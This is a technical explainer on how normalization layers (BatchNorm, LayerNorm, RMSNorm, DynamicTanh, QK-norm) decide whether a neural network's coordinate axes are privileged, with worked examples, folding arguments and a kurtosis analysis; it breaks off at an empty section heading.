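# Normalization Layers and Privileged Bases in Neural Networks

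## Neurons, directions and the three normalization layers

A privileged basis is a coordinate system whose axes stand out from the other directions in the same space. A neural network processes an input by computing a series of lists of numbers, called activation vectors. A vector of 768 numbers is a point in a 768-dimensional space. The native basis of that space has one axis for each position in the list, but other sets of axes describe the same points equally well. In two dimensions, for example, turning the axes until the first axis runs through the point (3, 4) changes that point's coordinates to (5, 0) but leaves its distance from the origin at 5. Such a turn is a rotation, which here means any change of basis that preserves lengths and angles, including reflections.

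The choice of axes matters to people trying to work out what a trained network computes. Some study single coordinates, looking for one that responds to, say, punctuation or French text. Others look for directions that may combine all the coordinates. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* that if the axes are arbitrary, a single coordinate is no more informative than a random direction. Methods that ignore the choice of axes miss part of the structure if the axes are privileged.

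Normalization layers rescale activations in the middle of the computation, mainly to keep training stable. They matter here because they do part of this rescaling coordinate by coordinate. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for steps in a standard language model that could single out coordinates of its main activation vector, and found only one notable candidate in the forward computation, layer normalization.

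### Neurons and coordinates

That main vector needs a closer look. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for every token (a word or a piece of one), and each layer reads from that vector and adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream. Attention blocks move information between tokens, while MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons) work on each token alone. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the MLP step as

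$$x \;\to\; x + g(xW_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ turns the vector into a new, usually longer list of numbers. The activation function $g$ then acts on each number separately, and $W_{\text{out}}$ brings the result back to the original size. ReLU, a common choice for $g$, replaces negative numbers with zero. The outputs of $g$ are the neurons. An entry of the residual stream is a coordinate, and no activation function acts on it directly.

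ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same vector becomes (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves this unchanged because it has no negative entries, so rotating back gives (1, −1). A ReLU network therefore depends on the axes on which its ReLUs act. Matrix multiplication alone doesn't create this dependence, because the next matrix can undo any rotation of its output.

Papers use the word "neuron" inconsistently. Ferrando and colleagues keep it for values that come out of an elementwise function and say "unit" or "dimension" elsewhere. De Varda and colleagues use it for the axes of a model's hidden state. He, Noci and colleagues (2024) also use it this way when they measure the residual stream in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*. A sentence about "neurons in language models" may therefore refer to the outputs of an elementwise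 function or to the axes of the hidden state, which are rather different objects. In convolutional image networks, which slide small filters across a picture, the usual word for a neuron is "unit".

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve of a certain orientation in an image. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) treat features as directions, so that an activation vector is the sum of the directions of all features present, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The classic example comes from word vectors, where king minus man plus woman gives queen, so gender behaves like a direction. Such a direction need not lie along an axis. A network may also represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. In their smallest example, Elhage and colleagues trained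 a network to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were dense, meaning present on nearly every input, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When features were absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

When five features are arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions, neighbouring features lie 72 degrees apart, so an active feature also shows up on each neighbour at 31% of its strength. This interference is tolerable because sparse features are seldom active together, and a nonlinear step such as ReLU can filter some of it out. But two neurons are too few for each of the five features to have its own, and whenever features outnumber neurons, some neurons have to respond to several unrelated features. These neurons are called polysemantic, and they appear to be the norm in large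 language models.

### The three layers

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the oldest of the three layers. Batch normalization, or BatchNorm, handles each coordinate $k$ on its own:

$$y_k = \gamma_k\,\frac{x_k-\mu_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+\epsilon}}+\beta_k$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ are the mean and variance of coordinate $k$ across a mini-batch, a small group of training examples processed together, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant for numerical stability. Training adjusts both the multiplier $\gamma_k$, called the gain, and the bias $\beta_k$. Ioffe and Szegedy added them because forcing every coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1 could limit what the layer can represent. A gain equal to the standard deviation and a bias equal to the mean would restore the original values.

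In a convolutional network, BatchNorm also averages over image positions. If a filter produces a grid of $p \times q$ values for each of $m$ images, the mean covers all $m\,p\,q$ values, and the whole grid shares one gain and one bias. After training, the network uses fixed averages from the training data, so BatchNorm applies one fixed multiplication and one fixed addition per coordinate.

Dependence on the batch is awkward when batches are small or when sequences vary in length. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, removed it by averaging in the other direction:

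$$y_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta_i,\qquad \mu=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d x_i,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d (x_i-\mu)^2}$$

LayerNorm computes a mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ from the $d$ coordinates of a single vector and uses them to normalize all of that vector's coordinates. In a transformer, each token therefore gets its own $\mu$ and $\sigma$. There is still one gain and one bias per coordinate, but they can no longer undo the normalization. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) explain in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* that a single set of $2d$ learned numbers cannot restore a different mean and spread for each of many vectors.

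Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that the subtraction of the mean was dispensable. Their RMSNorm leaves it out and divides by the root mean square instead:

$$y_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)},\qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d x_i^2}$$

RMSNorm usually has no bias. It performed about as well as LayerNorm on translation, image and question-answering tasks, and cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model. Simpler variants help isolate the effect of the gain. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah used one in which all coordinates share a single gain, and He and colleagues tested one with no gain.

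Suppose the input vector is (1, 2, 3, 6), every gain is 1 and every bias is 0. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, 3, to get (−2, −1, 0, 3), then divides by the standard deviation, about 1.87. The output is roughly (−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60). RMSNorm divides the original vector by its root mean square, about 3.54, which gives roughly (0.28, 0.57, 0.85, 1.70). RMSNorm shortens the vector but keeps its direction, since the coordinates are still in the ratio 1:2:3:6. LayerNorm changes the direction, and the third coordinate becomes 0 only because it equaled the mean. Both outputs have length 2, the square root of the number of coordinates.

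BatchNorm has no output for a lone vector during training. In a mini-batch with (3, 4, 1, 2), the vector (1, 2, 3, 6) becomes (−1, −1, 1, 1). With (0, 3, 4, 7) as its companion it becomes (1, −1, −1, −1). (A batch of two always produces plus or minus one, so this is an extreme case of a real dependence.)

Gupta and colleagues describe geometrically how LayerNorm turns a vector. Subtracting the mean removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1), and the division then scales the remainder to length $\sqrt d$. In the toy vector, the removed component is (3, 3, 3, 3), which is most of the original. But when they passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven trained language models, five with LayerNorm and two with RMSNorm, the hidden vectors in both groups had on average almost no component along the all-ones direction. Subtracting the mean therefore usually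 changes little, and the two layers differ less in practice than in their formulas.

BatchNorm is used mostly in convolutional image classifiers. Ioffe and Szegedy tested it on a version of the Inception network, and Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues note in *Bug or Feature²* (2026) that ResNets place it directly before the ReLU. Transformers originally used LayerNorm. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) lists GPT-2, BERT, OPT, BLOOM and the image model ViT as models that use LayerNorm, and T5, LLaMA, Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mamba-2 as models that use RMSNorm. Most large language models have since switched to RMSNorm, according to Raschka in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*. Much of the older interpretability research used GPT-2 or Pythia, which have LayerNorm, so its findings about centring may not apply to Llama or Gemma models, which use RMSNorm.

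### Where the layer sits

The position of the layer matters as well as its formula. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, write the two classic arrangements like this, where Block stands for an attention or MLP block:

$$\text{post-norm: } x \to \mathrm{Norm}\big(x+\mathrm{Block}(x)\big)\qquad\quad \text{pre-norm: } x \to x+\mathrm{Block}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(x)\big)$$

The original 2017 transformer used post-norm, so its gains multiplied the residual stream itself after every addition. In a pre-norm model, the gains multiply only the copy that each block reads. The stream stays unnormalized, usually until a final normalization before the output.

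Pre-norm replaced post-norm for reasons related to training. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) proves that in a post-norm model the expected gradients near the output are large at the start of training. This is why post-norm models need a warm-up phase with small steps, which pre-norm models can do without. However, nothing limits the size of what a pre-norm block adds to the stream, and Kim and colleagues observed the stream's variance growing exponentially with depth as training went on.

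Some newer models therefore normalize both the input and the output of each block, $x \to x+\mathrm{Norm}(\mathrm{Block}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)))$. These include Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and the model in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), whose output gains start at $1/\sqrt L$, where $L$ is the number of layers. Kim and colleagues also put OLMo 2 in this group, but Raschka describes it as normalizing only the output of each block. An output gain scales each coordinate of what the block adds to the stream, so learned per-coordinate scaling again enters the stream directly.

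### Three senses of "privileged"

Researchers use the word "privileged" for three different claims. The first, architectural privilege, means that the network's operations treat some axes differently, so one cannot freely rotate the basis without changing what the network computes. The activation function gives MLP neurons this privilege. Word vectors lack it because, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues point out, multiplying all of them by a random invertible matrix and the weights that follow by its inverse gives an identical model in different coordinates. In 2022 they listed the transformer's residual stream as also lacking a privileged basis.

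A basis is statistically privileged when activations along some of its axes have a different distribution from activations along random directions. The 2023 paper by Elhage, Lasenby and Olah started from a report of this in the residual stream, where a few coordinates reached values up to 20 times larger than in any other.

Semantic privilege means that single axes match interpretable features, or the axes of other systems, better than random directions do. De Varda and colleagues separate these two kinds of match. Convergence is the alignment of axes across independently trained models, or between a model and a brain, and testing for it does not require a notion of meaning. Content is the match between an axis and something a person can name, such as sentiment or grammatical number. Either could hold without the other.

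A direction can be privileged in one of the three senses but not in another. A polysemantic neuron in an MLP has architectural privilege but does not correspond to a single feature. Activation functions encourage features to align with neurons but cannot guarantee it, especially when there are more features than neurons. Statistical privilege can also appear without architectural privilege. In the model with a single shared gain, every operation on the residual stream treats all directions alike, but Elhage and colleagues still found heavy tails in the stream's native basis, which they tentatively attributed to the Adam optimizer.

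A few oversized coordinates do not make every coordinate meaningful. In a residual stream of 100 coordinates, for example, one might always hold the value 10 while the other 99 hold random mixtures of features. The first axis would be statistically special and the other 99 would be arbitrary. Even the special axis would carry no information about the text, because its value never changes.

The axis of a polysemantic neuron can still be semantically privileged, because semantic privilege is defined by comparison with random directions. De Varda and colleagues reject the inference from polysemantic neurons to meaningless single axes, because a unit that responds to several things may still prefer some particular piece of information more strongly than a random combination of units would.

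### Kurtosis

Kurtosis is the usual measure of statistical privilege. It shows how far a few large values dominate a set of numbers. For numbers that average zero,

$$\text{kurtosis}=\frac{\frac1d\sum_i x_i^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_i x_i^2\right)^2}$$

Researchers normally subtract the mean before computing kurtosis. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah compute it across the coordinates of one token's vector and then average over many tokens. A Gaussian, the bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3. Some authors subtract 3 and report "excess" kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian.

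He and colleagues use the same name for a different measure. They first compute each coordinate's root-mean-square size over all tokens, $s_j$, and then apply the formula to those $d$ sizes without subtracting a mean. The result ranges from 1, when all coordinates are equally large, to $d$, when one coordinate is far larger than the rest.

Suppose a vector has 99 entries of size 1 and one of size 10, with signs mixed so that the entries average roughly zero. The mean fourth power is 100.99 and the mean square is 1.99, so the kurtosis is about 25.5 (an excess kurtosis of 22.5). A random rotation keeps the vector's length at 14.1 but spreads the large entry over all 100 coordinates, and the kurtosis falls to about 3.

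The coordinates of a random direction in a large space behave like rescaled samples from a Gaussian. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah base their test on this. If every feature points in a random direction, an activation vector is a sum of such directions. Since a sum of Gaussians is also Gaussian, the kurtosis of the vector's coordinates should be 3. A clearly higher value means that the features are not randomly oriented relative to the native axes.

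The version used by He and colleagues has a different baseline. If 99 coordinates have a root-mean-square size of 1 and one has a size of 10, the score is again 25.5. If the coordinates vary independently from token to token, a random rotation lowers the score to about 1.5, because averaging over tokens evens out the sizes. In that case, a score of 3 on their scale is already well above what random axes would give.

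High kurtosis is also a poor measure of how many axes are special. If we take the earlier vector with one entry of 10 and apply a random rotation to only the other 99 entries, then 99 of the 100 axes are random, but the kurtosis is about 26, slightly higher than before.

A kurtosis of 3 does not prove that no basis is privileged. If each of 100 coordinates stands for exactly one feature, and the strengths of the features are independent and follow the same Gaussian, semantic privilege is as strong as it can be, but the kurtosis is 3 in the native basis and in every rotated one. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah acknowledge this gap but think it matters little, because many features are probably sparse, and sparse features that lie along axes produce heavy tails. This is a reasonable assumption about the features, but the test cannot check it.

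Averaging kurtosis over tokens can also hide a privileged basis. A vector whose entries are all 1 or −1 has a kurtosis of 1, well below the value of about 3 that a random rotation would give it, so its axes are special too. If some tokens have vectors like this and others have heavy-tailed ones, the average could still be 3.

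## Which changes of basis each layer allows

We can test algebraically whether a basis has architectural privilege by replacing an activation vector $x$ with $xA$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix, and checking whether new weights can compensate exactly. The native axes have no architectural privilege if the weights can compensate for every rotation, but they do if the weights can compensate only when $A$ reorders the coordinates or rescales them individually. The main tool is folding, or moving a gain, a centring step or a rotation into a neighbouring weight matrix without changing the network's output.

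### A residual stream without normalization

Every matrix that touches the residual stream either writes to it or reads from it. The embedding matrix $E$, which turns tokens into vectors, writes to it, and so does the output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ of each block. The input matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ of each block reads from it, as does the output head $W_{\text{head}}$, which turns the final vector into scores for the next token. In a transformer without normalization layers, we can undo any invertible $A$ by setting

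$$E\to EA,\qquad W_{\text{out}}\to W_{\text{out}}A,\qquad W_{\text{in}}\to A^{-1}W_{\text{in}},\qquad W_{\text{head}}\to A^{-1}W_{\text{head}}$$

The stream then holds $xA$ wherever it used to hold $x$. This change preserves addition, because $xA+yA=(x+y)A$. Each block still receives $xAA^{-1}W_{\text{in}}=xW_{\text{in}}$, so every neuron and output keeps its value.

Since $A$ may stretch or shear the space, neither angles nor axes are meaningful in such a stream. Two feature directions at right angles in one version can be 10 degrees apart in another version that computes the same function. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) notes that later blocks can absorb any invertible change of basis, but that the angles between the vectors that push a model towards particular words are preserved only if the change is a rotation, up to an overall scale.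 The claim about what blocks can absorb assumes that a block can be any function, and a block that has to begin with a normalization layer can absorb fewer changes of basis.

All layers must use the same $A$, because the skip connection adds the old stream to the new contribution and both have to be in the same basis. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) uses a different rotation for each block of a language model, so it has to insert an extra matrix on the skip path, $Q_{\ell-1}^{\top}Q_\ell$, to convert from one block's basis to the next.

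### RMSNorm fixes angles but chooses no axes

Write $N(x)=x/\mathrm{RMS}(x)$ for RMSNorm without a gain. The root mean square of a vector depends only on its length, and a rotation $R$ preserves length. Therefore

$$N(xR)=\frac{xR}{\mathrm{RMS}(xR)}=\frac{xR}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}=N(x)\,R$$

RMSNorm without a gain is thus rotation-equivariant, meaning that rotating before or after it gives the same result. Ashkboos and colleagues used this property to prove that the network computes the same function if we multiply the embedding, every output matrix and every output bias by $R$, and every reading matrix by its inverse $R^{\top}$, leaving the input biases unchanged. In *ARO* (2026), Gong, Zazo and colleagues describe the same procedure for a typical implementation, where the query, key, value and MLP input matrices read the stream, the attention and MLP output matrices write to it, and any position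 embeddings rotate with the token embeddings.

An overall scale factor is harmless too, since Zhang and Sennrich showed that RMSNorm ignores the size of its input. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) accordingly gives the freedom of the stream as a rotation times one positive number. (The small constant $\epsilon$ that implementations add under the square root makes the scaling slightly inexact. It does not affect the rotation.)

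No other change of basis works for RMSNorm. For example, suppose we double the first of two coordinates. RMSNorm maps (1, 0) to (1.41, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 1.41) with or without the doubling, so the only matrix that could compensate afterwards is the identity. But it maps (1, 1) to (1, 1) without the doubling and to (1.26, 0.63) with it, so no fixed matrix can compensate for all three inputs.

Let $N$ be RMSNorm, and suppose some $B$ satisfies $N(xA)=N(x)B$ for every $x$. Then $xB$ always points the same way as $xA$. A linear map that preserves every direction can only multiply all vectors by one number, so $B$ is a multiple of $A$. For the equation to hold, $A$ must then scale the length of every vector by the same factor, so $A$ is a rotation times a scalar. With RMSNorm, the stream therefore has comparable lengths in all directions and meaningful angles, but no preferred axes.

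Even the number of coordinates can change. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that the rotation can be a rectangular matrix with orthonormal columns, which places the stream inside a wider one without changing the function the network computes. A 768-dimensional stream could run on 1,000 coordinates, none of which would correspond to an original coordinate.

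Gong and colleagues tested what breaks the invariance by measuring the largest change in the next-token probabilities of a randomly initialized transformer with about a million parameters. With RMSNorm and one shared rotation, the change was essentially zero. A separate random rotation for each matrix changed the predictions noticeably, and separate general linear maps changed them far more. Replacing RMSNorm with LayerNorm while keeping the shared rotation had a very small effect. This last result is weak evidence about trained models, because in an untrained network the gains normally all equal 1 and a random vector has a very small component along the all-ones direction, so LayerNorm barely breaks the symmetry.

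### LayerNorm is centring followed by RMSNorm

We can write LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean as multiplication by a fixed matrix:

$$M=I-\tfrac1d\,\mathbf 1^{\top}\mathbf 1,\qquad xM=x-\mu\mathbf 1$$

Here $\mathbf 1$ is the row vector (1, 1, …, 1). The root mean square of $xM$ is exactly the standard deviation of $x$. So, with $\Gamma$ for the diagonal matrix that has the gains on its diagonal,

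$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)=N(xM)\,\Gamma+\beta$$

Ashkboos and colleagues use the same identity, with the factor $\sqrt d$ written separately.

Since $M$ deletes only the all-ones direction, a rotation commutes with $M$ only if it maps the all-ones vector to itself or to its negative. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason why LayerNorm, unlike RMSNorm, does not commute with all rotations. The restriction is small, because with 768 coordinates we can still rotate the remaining 767 dimensions freely. The all-ones direction also makes the same angle, 87.9 degrees, with all 768 coordinate axes, so it is not aligned with any of them.

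LayerNorm allows more changes of basis than RMSNorm along the all-ones direction $\mathbf 1$. Adding any multiple of $\mathbf 1$ to the input does not change LayerNorm's output, so a change of basis may stretch the all-ones component or mix any other components into it.

In a pre-norm model this last special direction disappears as well. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers*, prove it with three replacements:

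$$E\to EM,\qquad W_{\text{out}}\to W_{\text{out}}M,\qquad \mathrm{LayerNorm}\to\mathrm{RMSNorm}$$

Output biases have their mean subtracted in the same way. Everything written to the stream then has mean zero, so the stream always does too, and LayerNorm and RMSNorm give the same result on such vectors. This removes no information that any block could have used, because every block and the output head read the stream through a LayerNorm that would have removed the mean anyway. Jiang and colleagues also drop the last coordinate, since the others determine it. In (−2, −1, 0, 3), for example, the 3 is minus the sum of the rest. A LayerNorm transformer with $d$ coordinates is thus equivalent to a network that runs on $d-1$.

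Once we move the centring into the weights, the network becomes an RMSNorm network, and we can apply any rotation, including ones that change the all-ones vector.

### A gain in front of a weight matrix

That leaves the gain, which acts on coordinates one at a time. In a pre-norm model the next operation on the normalized vector is always a matrix multiplication, and two successive matrices amount to one:

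$$\big(N(x)\,\Gamma+\beta\big)W_{\text{in}}+b=N(x)\,(\Gamma W_{\text{in}})+(\beta W_{\text{in}}+b)$$

We store $\Gamma W_{\text{in}}$ as the new matrix and $\beta W_{\text{in}}+b$ as the new bias, and set the gain to 1. Every matrix that multiplies the normalized vector needs the same change. *DFRot* (Xiang and Zhang, 2024) lists five per layer in a LLaMA model: the query, key and value matrices in the attention block, and the two input matrices of the MLP. A mixture-of-experts model has more, because each layer has many alternative MLPs. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) reports that the model OLMoE appeared to collapse under compression until the gain was folded into all 64 experts, so the problem was the incomplete folding rather than the compression.

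Some models use one matrix as both the embedding and the output head. The final gain, just before the output head, must be folded into the head but not the embedding, so these models then have to store two separate matrices.

The axes matter if the gain must remain a vector of $d$ numbers. For example, if the gains are 1 and 2 and we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same operation becomes a matrix with 1.5 on the diagonal and 0.5, up to sign, off it. A gain vector can't represent the off-diagonal entries, though a weight matrix can. *Astro* (2026) similarly notes that merging a rotation into the gain replaces a coordinatewise multiplication with a full matrix multiplication, which takes more computation.

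Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, derives which rotations $R$ are allowed when the gains stay in the normalization layer. The new gains $\Gamma'$ must satisfy $R\,\Gamma'=\Gamma R$, or $R_{ij}(\gamma'_j-\gamma_i)=0$ for each entry, so column $j$ of the rotation can combine only coordinates that share one gain value. If all gains differ, each column has a single nonzero entry, and $R$ is a signed permutation, which only reorders coordinates and flips some signs. LayerNorm allows only reordering and one overall sign flip, because flipping signs separately would move the all-ones vector off the line it spans.

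Two coordinates could still mix if their gains matched in every normalization layer. Sweeney looked for such pairs in five public checkpoints from the Llama 3.2, SmolLM2 and TinyLlama families and found none, although some individual layers had hundreds of coordinates with matching gains. In numerical tests on seven models, allowed relabellings changed the output scores by at most 0.00013. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed them by more than 100.

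These restrictions apply only when the gain $\Gamma$ is stored separately from $W_{\text{in}}$. Folding the gain into $W_{\text{in}}$ removes them without changing the function, and no one can recover the gain from the product $\Gamma W_{\text{in}}$ alone. So in a pre-norm model, the one notable candidate source of a privileged basis that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found in the forward computation does not architecturally privilege the native axes.

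### Gains that no matrix can absorb

*Post-norm.* Here the normalized vector is itself the residual stream, so it also travels along the skip connection to the next addition:

$$x_{\ell+1}=N\big(x_\ell+\mathrm{Block}(x_\ell)\big)\,\Gamma$$

The reading matrices of the next block could take over $\Gamma$, but the skip connection has no matrix to put it in. We might hope to escape by using a different rotation before and after each normalization. Call them $R_\ell$ and $R_{\ell+1}$. They have to satisfy $R_\ell\Gamma'=\Gamma R_{\ell+1}$, and multiplying each side by its own transpose gives

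$$R_\ell\,\Gamma'^2R_\ell^{\top}=\Gamma^2$$

So $R_\ell$ has to turn one diagonal matrix into another. If the squared gains all differ, only signed permutations can do that. Inserting an extra matrix on the skip path would allow other rotations, but that matrix would stretch the stream by different amounts along the old native axes. Those directions would still be special in the new coordinates, so the native basis is architecturally privileged in the full sense. With LayerNorm in this position, the centring step cannot be removed either, because the gain and bias give the stream a new mean after every normalization.

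Papers on rotations do not always state this limit. Ashkboos and colleagues write the forward pass with the stream normalized after each addition, as in a post-norm model. Their theorem holds for that arrangement as long as RMSNorm has no gain, but the folding step that removes the gain works only in a pre-norm model. *QuaRot* (2024), which applies the theorem to compression, states the pre-norm assumption explicitly.

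*Sandwich normalization* is another name for Peri-LN, which normalizes both the input and the output of each block. *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers* (2025) traces it to a 2021 paper by Ding and colleagues. If $z$ is the block's result before the output normalization, the block adds $N(z)\,\Gamma_{\text{out}}$ to the stream. The input gain folds as before, but the output gain cannot be folded backwards into $W_{\text{out}}$, because the normalization between them does not commute with the gain, or forwards, because the next operation is an addition. The equation for the allowed rotations has the same form as in the post-norm case, so if the gains all differ in size, only signed permutations are allowed.

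Equal output gains would allow every rotation. The Arcee Trinity model's output gains all start at the same value, so its RMSNorm layers single out no axes at the start of training. Kim and colleagues also trained a version of Peri-LN with the output gain frozen at 1, which permanently allows every rotation if the normalization is RMSNorm. In other models, how strongly the basis is privileged in practice depends on how far apart the gains move during training. If they all stay within 1% of each other, a rotated model is very nearly equivalent to the original.

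The formulas in OLMo 2's report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), support Raschka's description of the model. Each block takes the raw stream as input, and only its output passes through RMSNorm. So OLMo 2 is not a sandwich model, but it applies its output gains right before the addition to the stream, as sandwich models do.

Some diffusion models compute the gain from each input at run time instead of storing it. *SoloQ* (2026) notes that fixed weights cannot in general absorb a rotation next to such a layer, because the required matrix would change with the input.

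*QK-norm.* In an attention head, one token is turned into a query $q$ and another into a key $k$, and the dot product of these vectors sets how strongly the first token attends to the second. Without normalization of $q$ and $k$, multiplying the query matrix by any invertible $C$ and the key matrix by the transposed inverse of $C$ leaves every dot product unchanged. Many models also use rotary position embedding, which rotates pairs of coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. *GaugeQuant* (2026) shows that the only rotations that then preserve the dot products are separate rotations within each pair, so rotary embedding singles out planes in the head but not individual axes.

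QK-norm applies a normalization to each query and key before the dot product. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) credits the idea to Henry and colleagues (2020) and gives the usual form, RMSNorm with one gain vector for queries and one for keys. Leaving aside rotary embedding and the constant scale factor, the score becomes

$$N(q)\,\Gamma_q\Gamma_k\,N(k)^{\top}$$

The two gains sit between two normalizations, so neither the query matrix nor the key matrix can absorb them. If the products of the gains all differ in size, the only allowed changes of basis inside a head are reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs, so the architecture gives the head a privileged basis. *IMU-1* (2026) describes a variant that avoids this by replacing the gain vectors with a single number.

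These gains affect neither the residual stream nor the values, which are the vectors that a head averages and passes on. The query and key matrices come between the residual stream and the gains. Averaging is linear, so the value matrix can absorb any invertible map of a head's values, and the output matrix can absorb its inverse.

### BatchNorm

BatchNorm behaves differently in training and at inference. In training, reordering the channels (the coordinates of an image network) just reorders the output. Multiplying a channel by a positive number leaves its normalized values unchanged, because its batch statistics scale with it, and multiplying by a negative number flips their sign.

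Rotating the channels before BatchNorm can give a different result from rotating them afterward. Take two uncorrelated channels with variances 9 and 1. If BatchNorm comes first, both variances become 1, and a 45-degree rotation leaves the channels uncorrelated. If the rotation comes first, the new channels are the sum and difference of the old ones, divided by $\sqrt2$. Each has variance $(9+1)/2=5$, and their covariance is $(9-1)/2=4$, so their correlation is $4/5=0.8$. BatchNorm then rescales each channel but leaves the correlation at 0.8.

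A later matrix could undo this for one batch, but the same matrix would not work for all batches. If the original variances had both been 5, for example, the rotated channels would have been uncorrelated to begin with. In general, when a new channel mixes two old ones, the proportions in which it contains the *normalized* old channels depend on the old channels' variances in the current batch. Only a matrix with one nonzero entry in each row and column avoids this, so BatchNorm makes every channel a privileged direction during training.

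At inference, BatchNorm multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds another. For example, with gain 2, bias 1, mean 3 and standard deviation 4, it computes $y=0.5x-0.5$. The preceding convolution can include both operations in its weights and bias. Removing the BatchNorm layers in this way doesn't change what a trained network computes, so any architectural privilege its channels still have comes from another source, usually the ReLU that follows.

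BatchNorm's dependence on the channels comes from a shortcut. Ioffe and Szegedy considered removing the correlations between channels as well, which is known as whitening, and settled for separate channels because full whitening was costly. Whitening comes in several versions, and they treat the axes quite differently. Let $X$ be a batch with its mean removed, one example per row, and $\Sigma$ its covariance matrix. The symmetric version computes $X\Sigma^{-1/2}$. After a rotation the covariance is $R^{\top}\Sigma R$, and

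$$XR\,(R^{\top}\Sigma R)^{-1/2}=XR\,R^{\top}\Sigma^{-1/2}R=\big(X\Sigma^{-1/2}\big)R$$

This version is rotation-equivariant, so it does not privilege any axes. In the example with variances 9 and 1, it leaves the channels uncorrelated whichever step comes first.

Whitening along principal components instead expresses the output in the directions of greatest variance. Rotating the input then changes nothing in the output except possibly some signs, because the axes come from the data. A third version processes the channels in order and subtracts from each what the earlier ones predict, so its output depends on the native axes and their order. Normalizing over a batch therefore privileges the channels only when it treats them separately.

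### Elementwise functions and DynamicTanh

In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) ask the same question about activation functions: for which matrices $A$ is there a matrix $B$ such that applying $A$ before the function equals applying $B$ after it? ReLU allows any reordering of the neurons combined with rescaling each by a positive factor, the latter because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cx)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for positive $c$. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, allows only reordering.

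A change of basis cannot mix neurons if the activation function $g$ is curved or kinked. Suppose a new neuron received $ax_1+bx_2$ with both $a$ and $b$ nonzero. To undo the mixing, we would need to write $g(ax_1+bx_2)$ as a function of $x_1$ plus a function of $x_2$, and that works only if the graph of $g$ is a straight line. Curved and kinked activation functions differ only in how much rescaling they allow.

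Godfrey and colleagues also prove a converse for ReLU. The axes can be recovered from the changes of basis ReLU allows, because no other finite set of directions stays the same under all of those changes. The function $g$ itself therefore makes the MLP neuron basis privileged, however the weights are rewritten. Gated MLPs, common in recent language models, apply the activation function to the output of one matrix and multiply the result, coordinate by coordinate, by the output of a second matrix. *PrismQuant* (2026) notes that a rotation cannot pass through this product either. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) adds that the branch without the activation function still allows each neuron to be rescaled separately.

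This matters for normalization because of a proposed replacement for it. DynamicTanh drops the statistics altogether and squashes each coordinate on its own:

$$y_i=\gamma_i\tanh(\alpha x_i)+\beta_i$$

The number $\alpha$ is learned and shared by all coordinates. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, so DynamicTanh shrinks extreme values somewhat like a normalization layer does. But it restricts changes of basis like an activation function. It allows only reordering the coordinates, flipping their signs (because $\tanh(-x)=-\tanh(x)$), and scaling them all by one positive number, which $\alpha$ can absorb. Sweeney cites a matching theorem by Sussmann (1992), who proved that tanh networks with one hidden layer and no redundant units are unique up to these reorderings and sign flips.

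With $\alpha=1$ and no gain or bias, DynamicTanh turns (2, 0) into (0.96, 0), which has length 0.96. If we rotate the input by 45 degrees to (1.41, 1.41), the output is (0.89, 0.89), which has length 1.26. RMSNorm would produce outputs of the same length for both inputs. A pre-norm transformer that uses DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm applies this function to the residual stream's own coordinates each time a block reads them. The architecture therefore privileges the stream's basis, which it does not do in an ordinary pre-norm model.

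### Why equal functions can train differently

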